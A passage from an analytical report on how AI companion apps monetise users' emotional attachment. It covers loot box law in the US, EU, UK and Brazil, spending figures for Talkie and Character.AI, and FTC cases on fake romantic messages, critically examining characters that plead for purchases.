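The second count concerned limited-time promotions, each featuring one especially desirable "five-star" hero. Each draw had a 0.3% chance of producing the featured hero and a 0.3% chance of producing a different five-star one. Advertising for the game described a "massive drop-rate boost". A player who pressed "Details" saw a picture of the hero with the figure 50%. Pressing a second "Details" button showed a base probability of 0.6% for a five-star character. The next paragraph, which some players had to scroll down to see, explained that half of those wins would be the featured hero. A player who found all of this could multiply 0.6% by 50% to get the true chance of 0.3%. Ferguson agreed that a reasonable person might instead have believed the chance was 50% per draw.

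To buy a draw, players paid dollars for Genesis Crystals, exchanged them one-to-one for Primogems, and traded 160 Primogems for a token. Each draw cost $2.42 to $2.67, depending on the size of the crystal pack. At a constant 0.3% chance per draw, the featured hero would take 333 draws on average and cost $807 to $890. But the game's guarantees limit the worst case to 180 draws, or about $436 to $481.

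Ferguson thought that treating the currency as deceptive "infantilizes the American consumer". Only two of the exchanges had rates other than one to one, and he compared the arithmetic to working out which jar of peanut butter is cheaper. The division is easy, as he says, but his comparison overlooks that the jars are priced in dollars and that shoppers know how many they need.

He objected to the fourth count on the grounds that parents could avoid the harm by withholding a credit card or using a phone's parental controls. On the fifth, he argued that no FTC precedent makes marketing illegal for being too enticing. He disliked loot boxes and accepted that aiming "virtual slot machines" at children might be unfair, but he wanted strong evidence of substantial injury that consumers couldn't avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh. Anyone asking the FTC to act against a character's sad requests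 for gifts would probably need the same evidence, though his argument about parents wouldn't apply to adult users.

ESRB, the North American games ratings body, lists the main terms. Cognosphere had to:

- pay $20 million
- delete the data it had collected from children under 13, unless it obtained their parents' consent
- stop selling loot boxes to anyone under 16 without parental consent
- let players buy loot boxes directly with real money whenever it sold them for virtual currency

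The company also said it would give US players more information about its currency and rewards, according to Android Authority (2025).

The settlement binds only Cognosphere, and no court ruled on the FTC's arguments. Still, the agency did not have to prove that a hero in a game was a prize or that the draws were gambling. A companion app that advertised misleading odds for a card could face the same deception claim, whatever the card was worth.

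### Europe's rules on currency

In March 2025, the network of EU consumer authorities published principles on in-game currency. According to Mobidictum's *EU's consumer protection push could hit mobile game revenues*, companies should show the price of items in euros, avoid misleading bundles and offer clear refunds. The authorities issued the principles alongside an action against Star Stable, a Swedish company whose online horse game is popular with children, over practices that included directly urging children to buy things. The principles aren't binding in themselves, but they explain how the authorities interpret existing consumer law.

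The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026, would write much of this into a regulation. The law firm Entropy notes that most respondents to the Commission's public consultation wanted new rules on in-game purchases, not just better enforcement of the old ones.

Article 14 would require traders to show the real-money value of anything priced in a currency that people can buy. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), companies couldn't use bulk discounts to make that value look lower. The 160-coin draw in the earlier example would have to appear as $1.60 even if the app offered cheaper coins to people who bought thousands at once. The label still wouldn't show that a user has to buy a $5 pack to get one draw.

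Article 15 covers paid "variable reward systems", which include loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs. Adults could still buy them, but companies would have to publish the odds for each type of item and let users switch the whole system off. Evans (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes*, adds that the draft provides for spending limits.

The draft rules are stricter where a product is directed at minors or the company knows with reasonable certainty that a user is under 18. The company couldn't sell that user random rewards at all, and paid currency would be off until a parent approved it. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), discussing the same threshold elsewhere in the draft, notes that companies wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor. Companies whose companion apps ask for little more than a date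 of birth might therefore know less about their users' ages than they could. Age ratings and marketing would also count as evidence, so a company whose app is full of cartoon characters couldn't rely entirely on users' claims to be adults.

The currency rule refers to traders, not just games companies, so it should cover companion apps. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that the proposal does not exclude gambling. A regulator could therefore apply the proposal's consumer rules to a card draw without first deciding whether the draw is gambling.

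Games trade bodies called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). Some of their complaints have merit. Petrov reports that they expect regulators to treat every game with an age rating below 18 as directed at children, and Germany's industry association objects to applying the same bans to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds. BEUC, a European consumer group, welcomed the proposal. The European Parliament and the member states can still change it, and companies would have 12 months to comply after it became law. The Commission wants the power to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

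### Age limits in Britain and Brazil

The British government decided that loot boxes weren't gambling and asked the games industry to regulate itself. In July 2023 the industry published its principles, which included parental consent for children's purchases and clear information about odds. There was already some reason to doubt that self-regulation would work. When Xiao and two colleagues examined popular iPhone games in Britain, only 64% of those with loot boxes disclosed their odds, although Apple required all of them to do so.

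The UK government has published its own evaluation, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026). Researchers surveyed more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children and found that 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes. Parental controls were widely available, but a third of parents lacked a basic understanding of what loot boxes are. Such parents can approve a purchase without giving informed consent.

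On December 4, 2026, ministers set out four areas for improvement: age checks, awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting. The industry's detailed plan is due in late January 2027, and the government will consider legislation if progress is slow, according to *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026). The agreement is with the games trade body Ukie, so a companion-app company that doesn't think of itself as a games company may never have heard of it.

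In June 2026, PEGI, the European games ratings body, began giving games with paid random items a rating of at least 16. Petrov notes that this moved *EA Sports FC*, the successor to *FIFA*, up from PEGI 3. A rating warns parents but doesn't stop a 12-year-old who already has the game from playing it.

Brazil has gone further and banned loot boxes in electronic games that are aimed at children and teenagers or that they are likely to use. The ban applies to loot boxes by name, which avoids the argument about prizes. But it covers electronic games, and a companion app may not count as one. Linky has levels, leaderboards and a game centre, so a regulator could plausibly call it a game. An app with only conversation and a weekly card draw would be harder to classify as a game.

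### What happens when there is no chance

The three-part gambling test separates a random draw from the purchases that companion apps more often sell.

| What the user does | Stake | Chance | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a card with bought coins | Yes | Yes | Depends on the country |
| Draws a card with coins earned by logging in | Doubtful | Yes | Depends on the country |
| Buys a $5 coat because the character says it is cold | The user pays | No | The user receives the coat |
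| Keeps a subscription because the character pleads | The user pays | No | The user receives the service |

A fixed-price gift isn't gambling, even if it costs $500, the character cries for it and the user can't afford it, because the user knows what they are buying. But if the character acts delighted by one gift and barely reacts to the next, the user is in a sense paying for a chance of affection. Some of the new chatbot laws address unpredictable rewards of this kind, but an ordinary gambling statute would be poorly suited to them.

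The two kinds of selling can also occur together. A character could say how much it hopes the user will draw its rare winter card. Gambling law might apply to the draw, but it would give a regulator no way to address the character's request, which could be why the user paid for a hundred draws instead of five. Publishing the odds would help a user who had misjudged them, but would do less for one who knew the odds and didn't want to disappoint the character.

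However, several remedies from the loot box debate don't depend on chance and could apply unchanged to gifts and subscriptions. If an app listed prices in real money, the user would see that the coat costs $5 rather than 500 coins. If it also let people pay the exact amount, as the Genshin settlement requires for loot boxes, buying a gift wouldn't leave them with spare coins and a reason to buy more. The proposed European off switch for random rewards has no direct equivalent for gifts, but a company could let users turn off a character's requests for purchases while keeping the rest of its personality.

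Parental consent rules would also be easy to apply to companion apps, although the British survey suggests that the phrase "in-app purchases" would not tell parents enough. They would need to know that a character their child talks to every night may ask for things. Consent rules would not protect adults, including the lonely adults with credit cards whom companion apps are best placed to find.

A spending limit would protect that customer as well. With a limit of $50 a month, a user could buy ten $5 gifts, or 25 of the $2 draws in the earlier example, which would give a 22% chance of getting the wanted card. The limit would work best if the user set it in advance and had to wait a day or two to raise it, because the character might be pleading for a purchase when the user tries to raise it. A company could apply the limit without deciding whether any message was manipulative, and a regulator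 could check compliance from payment records without reading anyone's conversations.

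## What is known about how much users spend, and why

A company's payment records would show how many users pay, how much they spend, and what the character said just before each purchase, but companies rarely publish anything so detailed. The fullest public figures come from MiniMax, whose draft prospectus reports Talkie and its Chinese sister app Xingye separately from the company's video and audio tools.

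### Talkie's paying users

| Talkie and Xingye combined | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly users | 12.4 million | 20.1 million |
| New users | 55.1 million | 51.0 million |
| Users who paid at least once | 489,100 | 1,390,400 |
| Revenue from subscriptions | $2.9 million | $6.6 million |
| Revenue from in-app top-ups | $0.7 million | $1.0 million |
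| Revenue from advertising | $9.9 million | $11.2 million |
| Average spending per paying user | $7 | $5 |

The number of paying users nearly tripled in a year, while monthly users rose by 62%. The share of users who pay is harder to calculate. Dividing nine months of payers by the average monthly users gives 6.9% for 2025, which is too high because more people are active over nine months than in an average month. New users are a better basis for comparison, since they all joined during those nine months. The number of payers was 2.7% of the number of new users in 2025, up from 0.9% in 2024. The true share was probably lower because older users were active too, though MiniMax counts devices and accounts, and some people have several.

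Talkie users who paid spent an average of $5.44 in nine months. Paying users of Hailuo, the same company's video generator, spent an average of $56 over the same period. Talkie's low average suggests that many people made one small purchase, or subscribed briefly at a low price, and then stopped.

Advertising brought in 60% of the two apps' revenue in 2025, and top-ups, which buy credits for virtual items, brought in 5%. If a Talkie character asked for a gift and the user bought credits to pay for it, the money would be in that 5%, so requests for gifts can't have earned the company much directly. Pleas that kept people subscribed could have earned it more, since subscriptions brought in seven times as much as top-ups.

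MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from consumer products doubled to $42.6 million, and credits "stronger willingness to pay", among other things. This total is less informative than earlier results because it combines Talkie with Hailuo, which was already earning nearly as much as Talkie in 2025.

### Estimates for other apps

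Character.AI charges $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It had about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024, according to Rijo, who cites earlier coverage. That is about 0.7% of the platform's 20 million monthly users in early 2025.

The company's bankruptcy declaration gives no newer subscriber count. At $9.99 each, about 280,000 subscribers would account for the $2.8 million in subscription revenue in August 2026. That is 2.3% of the 12 million monthly users. The number could be higher if some subscribers paid a discounted price. The share of users who subscribe seems to have tripled, but partly because the total number of users fell, and the teenagers the company barred from open-ended chat were probably among the least likely to pay.

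Character.AI also began selling in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites 404 Media's reading of the declaration. These sales would be the most relevant to gifts, but the published accounts give no separate figure for them.

Estimates from app stores cover more companies in less detail. Gadget Review cites Appfigures data showing that companion apps' revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18 in 2025. Each period's revenue includes renewals by people who downloaded the app earlier. As those subscribers accumulate, revenue per download rises even if no customer pays more than before, so the increase doesn't show that people became twice as willing to pay.

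Digital Today reports a Sensor Tower estimate that in-app purchase revenue from companion apps grew about 30% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with the previous quarter, faster than any other type of generative AI app. That growth could come from more customers, higher spending by existing ones, or both.

### Light and heavy spenders

Talkie's published average of $5.44 per paying user in 2025 could hide a few people who spent far more. If 1% of payers, or 13,900 people, had spent $200 each, they would have accounted for 37% of user spending, and the other 99% would have spent an average of about $3.50. MiniMax counts someone as a paying user whether they bought one pack of credits or a hundred.

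In video games, the top 5% of loot box buyers generate about half of the revenue. Spending on companion apps may be equally concentrated among a few users, but the apps' published figures don't show whether it is.

It is also unclear who the heavy spenders are. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) cites Appfigures data in which 65% of adult companion-app users are aged 18 to 24 and two-thirds are male. Yet he reports that the highest-earning companion app of 2025 was Lovey Dovey, which its maker aims at women, so heavy spenders may be quite different from typical users.

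Claypool also describes a Harvard Business School case study of how Replika tried to make money. Replika's own research found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as "bipolar disorder, emotional trauma, terminal illness, autism, divorce, or losing a job". Heavy users don't necessarily spend heavily, but if Replika's do, the company gets much of its income from people who are ill or in trouble, and a character's plea reaches those people most often.

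Revenue totals don't show refund rates, which would help show how many customers regret paying. Some app reviewers come close to asking for a refund. Rauh and colleagues quote a Nomi user who wrote that "after it took my money" they still couldn't do what a subscriber should be able to do, and a Linky user who complained that they had no way to cancel. Both objected to the product or the billing, not to the character.

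### The reasons people give

Some users say they pay for advertised features, such as voice calls or explicit content. Others pay to continue a conversation, like the woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who used up her free messages trying to win back an angry AI boyfriend.

People also pay to keep a particular character. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers, as Claypool notes. Until OpenAI retired the model several months later, users had to subscribe to continue the relationship. It is unclear how many people subscribed for this reason, but the episode shows that attachment can give users a reason to pay even when the model expresses no wants.

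People's explanations of their own purchases are weak evidence. A man who subscribes just after his companion says it is lonely may tell an interviewer that he wanted the companion to have a better memory, and he may believe it. Someone who has come to resent the app may blame a purchase on a plea that didn't influence it.

### Whether expressed wants cause spending

Even complete payment records could mislead us about why users pay. Suppose users who had heard their character plead were seven times as likely to pay as those who hadn't. The pleas might still have no effect on spending, as an invented example with 1,000 users shows.

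| | Users | Share who pay | Share who hear a plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Casual users | 900 | 1% | 10% |

Attached users hear more pleas because they chat more. In this example, about 17 of the 170 people who hear a plea pay (10%), compared with about 12 of the 830 who don't hear one (1.5%). Attachment caused this difference by making people both chat more and pay more, and the pleas had no effect on whether anyone paid.

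Another explanation is that people pay for features they value. Talkie's revenue fits this fairly well, since seven-eighths of what users paid was for subscriptions, which unlock features. But the value of a feature is hard to separate from the user's relationship with the character. Few people would pay for voice calls with a character they didn't care about, and better memory is attractive largely because it makes the character seem to know the user.

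Heavy spenders may also differ from other users before they open the app. Someone going through a divorce might spend more on a companion, a dating site and takeaway food in the same month. If Replika's heavy users were already in difficulty when they joined, their spending isn't proof that the character led them to spend, though their difficulties could still make its pleas more effective.

Random assignment deals with all of these problems. De Freitas, Kirk, Irvine and their colleagues all used it, but none of them measured payments. Jessie, the chatbot in the farewell studies, asked users only to stay a little longer, and someone willing to send two more messages may not be willing to pay $5. The chatbots in the month-long UK trial didn't plead with users or sell anything. Chai's tests are the closest to commercial conditions because they used real customers of a live app. If the extra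 users who stayed to day 30 paid at the usual rate, payments would rise by as much as retention did, but people who would otherwise have left may be less willing to pay.

These experiments make it plausible that a character's behaviour affects revenue. They don't show how much a plea adds to spending, which a company could measure much more easily than an outsider.

### What a plea could be worth

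Character.AI's accounts give a rough idea of where any money from a companion's pleas would have to come from. If all 12 million monthly users chatted for two hours every day, their use would total 720 million hours a month. August's $2.5 million in advertising revenue would then be about a third of a cent per hour. According to Bot Mutiny, the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August. That is about $7 million a month, or roughly one cent per hour. Most people don't log in every day, so both hourly figures are too low, but computing would still cost almost three times what the ads bring in.

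Jessie's line "I exist solely for you" kept people talking for 26 seconds longer than a plain goodbye. If a million Character.AI users each stayed 26 seconds longer, the company would earn about $25 from advertising and spend about $70 on computing. The $70 is based on average computing costs, and one more message may cost less, but the company would clearly make little money from the extra time. If the line led one in 10,000 of those users to subscribe for a month, the company would take in almost $1,000.

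At these rates, a character that only begs people to keep chatting could lose its company money. A company that tracks conversation length because it is easy to measure might not notice the loss.

### The risk of annoying customers

The backlash against the needy message in the farewell studies gives companies a commercial reason to avoid pleading. Only about 2% or 3% of users pay, so driving many of them away would hurt a company's revenue.

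The strength of this deterrent depends on when the character pleads. Suppose that 143 of 1,000 subscribers, or one in seven, are about to cancel this month. If a plea changes the minds of one in eight of them, the company keeps 18 customers. But if the character pleads with all 1,000 in ordinary conversation, the company is worse off if this drives away more than 18 (about 2%) of the 857 who had no plans to leave.

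The company avoids most of the risk of backlash by having the character plead only with people who have already said they are cancelling. They might still leave an angry review or complain to a regulator, but the main loss from annoying a customer is the subscription, and the company was already likely to lose that. Fear of backlash should therefore deter companies from constant clinginess more than from a single sad message at the end.

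### Relief from loneliness

Companion apps can also help people. Claypool, a critic of the industry, describes a Harvard Business School study in which talking to an AI companion relieved adults' loneliness for a time and worked better than watching YouTube videos. The conversations lasted 15 minutes and the study ran for a week. In a survey of 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. That result should be taken seriously, though it represents only about 30 people, all of them existing users, and nobody can know what would have happened to them without the app.

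Users also report benefits unprompted. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that 6.2% described improvements in their mental health and 4.2% credited their companions with helping them through a crisis. The real shares could be higher, since most posts there are about other things. They could also be lower among users in general, since people who had a bad experience have less reason to join.

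Evidence on longer use is less encouraging. Claypool cites a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT, which isn't sold mainly as a companion. Those who spent more time each day with the chatbot were significantly lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. But people largely chose how long to chat, so the lonelier ones may have chatted more.

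The two studies are compatible, because a lonely person can feel better after each conversation and still be lonelier than most people a month later. Claypool suggests the relief itself could do harm, since loneliness prompts people to seek company, and someone who soothes it with a chatbot may make less effort to see friends. That is plausible, but comparing heavy and light users can't establish it. Kirk and colleagues' randomized trial is better evidence on lasting effects, and it found no detectable benefit from a month with a warm chatbot.

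Relief from a companion AI can be worth $9.99 a month even if it lasts only an evening, just as people pay for the brief relief of a film or a hot bath. But the benefit seems to come from feeling heard, and a character can listen without asking the user to buy it things such as a coat. Flourish's companion made no emotional appeals when users left.

A companion character's wants don't have to cost money, since the user could look after the character just as well by talking to it or by choosing a coat from a free wardrobe. A fair argument for giving a character wants is that being needed is good for people too. Plenty of pet owners are less lonely because their pets need things, and a companion that never wanted anything might be dull.

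### Paying for a story

Adults often spend money on fictional characters, for example when they buy romance novels or dating games. Most companion users know that the character is software, and some deliberately choose a jealous or desperate one because they enjoy the drama. The average paying Talkie user spent less in nine months than many people spend on one lunch. Even if users want to spend $120 a year on a companion, it is hard to see why anyone should stop them.

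Critics worry about companion AIs that seem unhappy until the user pays to cheer them up. The company controls both how unhappy the character seems and how much it costs to cheer it up, and the character appeals to the user by name. This differs from a sad novel, where the reader pays first and gets the sadness as part of the story, and the novelist can't make a character's suffering depend on whether a particular reader buys the sequel.

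A $5 coat for a companion character is an optional part of the game if kind words comfort it just as well. If only the coat works, or if the character is miserable again the next morning, the user is paying for relief from a problem that the company created.

The argument from adult choice also assumes that people know what they are choosing. Unclear prices weaken that assumption, and so does the way some relationships start. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 10.2% of posts described a relationship that began unintentionally, often while the person was using a chatbot for work, while 6.5% described a deliberate start. Someone who subscribed for help with spreadsheets didn't agree to have a character express longing for them. But people also form human friendships unintentionally, and a subscriber can reconsider every month.

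Some users find it harder than others to reconsider their spending. Claypool notes that loneliness is especially common among people on low incomes, so $120 a year may matter most to the users who find it hardest to leave. People who are ill or going through a divorce still have the right to buy a companion, but it is less safe to assume that a purchase they make while a character expresses distress reflects what they would choose on a calmer day. A company that wanted to respect that choice could ask users at the start whether they want a character that requests paid gifts, and turn the requests on only for those who say yes.

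## General consumer law and the cases on simulated affection

Suppose a companion character tells an adult user, "I'll be so lonely tonight unless you subscribe", and the user pays $9.99. Chance plays no part in the sale, so gambling law doesn't apply. But some general consumer law rules cover false or forceful emotional appeals by businesses.

In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC needs to prove only one of the two.

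### Can software mislead someone who knows it is software?

A company would reply that nobody who knows the character is software believes it will be lonely. But under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a message can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a seller targets a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message, so an app that advertises to lonely people could be held to a stricter standard. The FTC would still need evidence that a fair number of those people believed the character would be lonely, and the company would argue that they were enjoying a story.

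The agency could avoid arguing about whether machines have feelings by focusing on claims that anyone can check. "Tonight" implies that something will happen to the character while the user is away, but the model is idle until the app calls it again. "Unless you subscribe" implies that paying will solve the problem. If paying users hear the same complaint the next evening, the company has made a false claim about what its subscription does, which is ordinary deception.

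Advocacy groups have already relied on checkable claims in a related dispute. In June 2025, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) asked state attorneys general, licensing boards and the FTC to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. Its objections included false credentials and false promises of confidentiality. Investigators can check whether a character has a therapist's licence without deciding what the character feels.

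A user can also know that a character is software without knowing that the company has told it to sell. The FTC said in a 2015 policy statement that an advertisement is deceptive if its format misleads people about whether it is advertising. If a company's hidden instructions tell the character to bring up the subscription whenever the user confides in it, the message is an advertisement that looks like part of a private conversation. This argument seems stronger than the one about loneliness, because it would apply even to a user with no illusions about the character's inner life. It would be weaker if the model produced the message by imitation and the company had no part in it.

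The FTC must also show that the claim matters to the decision to buy. If a company had tested the line and found that it raised sales, the test results would be evidence of this.

### Could the user have avoided the harm?

The unfairness test doesn't require a false belief, so it better fits cases where users feel guilty about leaving a character they know is artificial. But each part of the test presents a difficulty.

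The injury has to be substantial. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small loss to many people can qualify, so if a companion's plea led 50,000 users to pay for one month, their combined payments of about $500,000 could be enough. But those users also received a month of the service, so they lost less than they paid. The statement also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A user's guilt would help explain why they paid, but the FTC would normally have to show a financial or physical injury.

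The harder question is whether users can reasonably avoid the loss. An adult who sees the price and the plea can close the app, but the FTC's 1980 statement explains that the agency intervenes when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. One of its examples is undue influence over "highly susceptible" buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to people with cancer. One sad message hardly obstructs a contented adult's choice. A system comes much closer to doing so if it waits until a user has described a bereavement and then makes the character plead for a subscription, particularly if it does this every night.

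The company would also argue that users benefit, since many want a character that seems to need them. The FTC could answer that a character can express affection without connecting it to a payment, so banning the connection would take very little away from users.

Andrew Ferguson, who opposed the unfairness counts in the *Genshin Impact* case before becoming the FTC's chairman, has been sceptical of arguments of this kind. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) quotes a separate September 2024 statement of his on the emotional harm of targeted advertising: "lawmakers and regulators should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". A case against a companion app would have to focus more on the sale and the pressure that produced it than on the user's feelings.

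### Dating sites that invented admirers

The FTC has more experience with companies that faked romantic interest from human beings. In October 2014 it announced its first case against an online dating service, the English company JDI Dating, which ran 18 websites. New users could set up a profile for free. Almost immediately, they received messages that seemed to come from people nearby who were interested in them or wanted to meet. To reply, they had to buy a membership for $10 to $30 a month.

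Most of the admirers were computer-generated profiles that JDI called "Virtual Cupids". The only sign that a profile was fake was a small "VC" symbol, which the FTC alleged users were unlikely to notice or understand. The agency called the messages deceptive and accused JDI of renewing memberships without proper consent. JDI agreed to pay $616,165 and to stop misrepresenting where messages came from.

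Despite its age, JDI's case resembles a companion app's, because JDI used software that expressed desire in order to sell subscriptions. A companion app also can't rely on an obscure label like JDI's symbol to correct a false impression, though an app that advertises an "AI girlfriend" discloses far more than JDI did.

Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, used fake profiles of women to turn men with free accounts into paying customers. Men had to pay to send messages or virtual gifts. According to the FTC, the site used the fake profiles until August 2014 and had 19 million American customers, though the agency didn't say that all of them had heard from a fake profile. The FTC brought its case after a huge data breach, so it combined a deception claim about the profiles with claims about poor security and about a paid deletion service that hadn't deleted everything.

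In December 2016 the site's operators settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia for a total of $1.6 million. The FTC's part of the judgment was $8.75 million, but the agency suspended most of it because of the company's finances, after a payment of $828,500. It's impossible to tell how much of the penalty related to the invented women.

### Match and the limits of the theory

Match Group's case was different because the company hadn't written the false messages. In September 2019 the FTC sued over notices such as "You caught his eye", which Match.com emailed to people with free accounts. Recipients needed a subscription to see who had contacted them. The FTC alleged that millions of these contacts came from accounts Match had already flagged as probable scams, and that Match shielded paying subscribers from emails sent by the same accounts.

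According to Match's own analysis, which was used in the complaint, people bought 499,691 subscriptions between June 2016 and May 2018 within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement about a fraudulent contact. Some of them were probably about to subscribe anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the advertisement caused every purchase, but the figure shows what a regulator can obtain from a company's records. The equivalent for a companion app would be the number of purchases made within a day of a plea, ideally compared with purchases by similar users who had not received one.

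In March 2022 a federal court in Texas dismissed two of the FTC's counts against Match, one for deception over the notices and one for unfairness in exposing customers to fraud. It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. The scammers had written the messages, and the court treated Match's notices as part of passing them on.

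The rest of the case continued until 2025, when Match agreed to a $14 million judgment. Levine (2026) explains in *Match Group $14M FTC Settlement (Match.com)* that this resolved claims about a six-month guarantee, the cancellation process and Match's treatment of customers who disputed charges. The settlement therefore did not penalize Match for fake romance. By late November 2026 there was still no claim form for refunds.

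A companion company would find it harder to use Section 230, because its own model generates the character's words. A platform like Character.AI could argue that the user who wrote a jealous persona provided the content. That defence might cover the text of the persona, but the platform's model still wrote the request for money, and the user's persona probably did not include the platform's prices.

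Companies might also claim that a character's lines are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. The ruling did not settle the question, but however courts answer it, a demand for payment would be easier to regulate than a story.

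### Sendit's fake messages

The case with wording closest to a companion's plea concerns Sendit, a messaging app popular with teenagers. Users post a prompt such as "ask me anything" on Snapchat or Instagram, and their contacts reply anonymously. *United States of America v. Iconic Hearts Holdings, Inc* (2025), a complaint by the U.S. Department of Justice, alleges that the company wrote many of the replies itself from early 2021 to late 2024. One of them began, "Would it be crazy if I missed you". Others included "I like you guess who it is" and "I know what you did".

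Iconic Hearts, the company behind Sendit, allegedly sent about 279 million of these messages from a stock of more than 175. Staff called them "engagement posts". Investigators received some after posting a prompt that no real person could see.

Beneath each message was a button for finding out who had sent it. The steps were:

1. The user pressed the button and saw an offer of hints or the sender's identity.
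2. To get them, the user bought a "Diamond Membership", often for $8.99 or $9.99.
3. The charge repeated every week until the user cancelled, which at the higher price comes to about $520 a year.
4. The app gave a hint, which for a fake message was itself invented. One buyer got the same hint for three fake messages, that the senders were "located in long beach and have an iphone".
5. For a real message, the company generally charged another $29.99 to reveal the sender's name.

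The government alleges that the company made tens of millions of dollars from members after falsely promising them information about senders. That figure includes money from people responding to real messages, so it doesn't measure what the company earned from fake ones. In its announcement, the FTC also stressed that the company didn't clearly tell buyers about the weekly billing, so they could have thought they were paying a single fee.

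The complaint has four counts, and they would carry over to a companion app to different degrees.

| Count | Allegation | Would it carry over to a companion app? |
|---|---|---|
| Children's privacy | The company collected data from children under 13 without parental consent | Only if the app has users that young and the privacy rule covers it |
| Deception | It misrepresented who sent the messages and what the membership offered | The first part does not, if the user knows the character is AI; the second could |
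| Unfairness | It tricked children and teenagers with provocative and romantic messages | Partly, but the count does not cover adults |
| Subscription terms | It hid the price and the renewal in tiny, faint text | Yes, whatever the character says |

The unfairness count is the most useful one for understanding companion apps. The government argues that families couldn't reasonably avoid the cost "because they were unaware the messages were fake", and that the messages benefited no one. A typical companion user knows that a company's software wrote "I missed you", and may well enjoy reading it. Without that deception, the government would have to argue from pressure alone, and none of these cases rested on pressure alone.

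The defendants moved to dismiss the case in February 2026. According to MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026), they argued that the FTC had borrowed its allegations from an earlier case against a rival app, NGL, without showing that Sendit had sent fake messages to users under 13 or knew it was collecting children's data. NGL had agreed in 2024 to pay $5 million over similar claims. The judge denied the Sendit motion on April 13, and the defendants filed their answer on May 7, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). The ruling lets the government try to prove its allegations but doesn't establish that they are true.

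None of these cases produced a judgment after trial on whether selling with invented affection is illegal. JDI and Ashley Madison settled, and the court in Match dismissed the claim for a reason unrelated to whether the notices misled anyone. The FTC's theory that fake human interest is deceptive is fairly secure because it involves a plain lie about who is writing, but a theory about openly artificial affection would be new.

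### The complaint against Replika

Three advocacy groups tried to persuade the FTC to take that step. On January 28, 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint against Luka, which makes Replika. The Tech Justice Law Project describes the filing as a "Complaint and Petition for Investigation" in *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*. Anyone can send the FTC such a request, which doesn't start a lawsuit or require the agency to act.

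Much of the complaint concerns advertising. The groups accuse Luka of promising therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstating research and using testimonials from people who don't exist. They also object to claims that Replika can teach languages and improve users' finances. An investigator could check these allegations without deciding whether a character's affection is manipulative.

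The spending allegations are closer to monetized emotional pressure. Chow reports that, besides the blurred "romantic" pictures that led to an upgrade screen, the groups allege that characters sent messages about upgrading during especially emotional or sexually charged parts of conversations. This timing would be important evidence because it suggests that the messages were timed for when a user would find it hardest to refuse. But people have many of their most intense conversations on companion apps, so some upgrade messages would arrive during them by chance. To establish a pattern, the groups would need to show that the messages appeared more often at emotional moments than at dull ones.

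The complaint also challenges Replika's overall design, arguing that its human-like features deceive users into unhealthy attachments and cause financial and psychological harm. Encode calls the app "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". This is the least certain part legally, since it would treat the ordinary appeal of a companion app as deception. The claim about upgrade messages is narrower, and Luka would have an obvious way to comply by keeping sales messages out of intimate conversations.

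Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Some websites report that Luka settled with the FTC, but the agency doesn't appear to have announced a case or a settlement.

Another advocacy group has complained about spending on a companion platform without mentioning emotions. In a March 2026 letter, Truth in Advertising (2026) asked the FTC to investigate Shapes, which offers AI characters to users as young as 13. The platform advertises access to its AI models as free, but more than half of them require its virtual currency. According to the letter, the company automatically enrolls buyers of the currency in "auto top-up", discloses this only in fine print, and can keep charging them until they turn it off. If that is accurate, a user whom a character persuades to buy currency once could be charged many times. The FTC could act on the top-ups without examining users' conversations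 with the characters.

### What the FTC asked seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. They were Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. The orders rely on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

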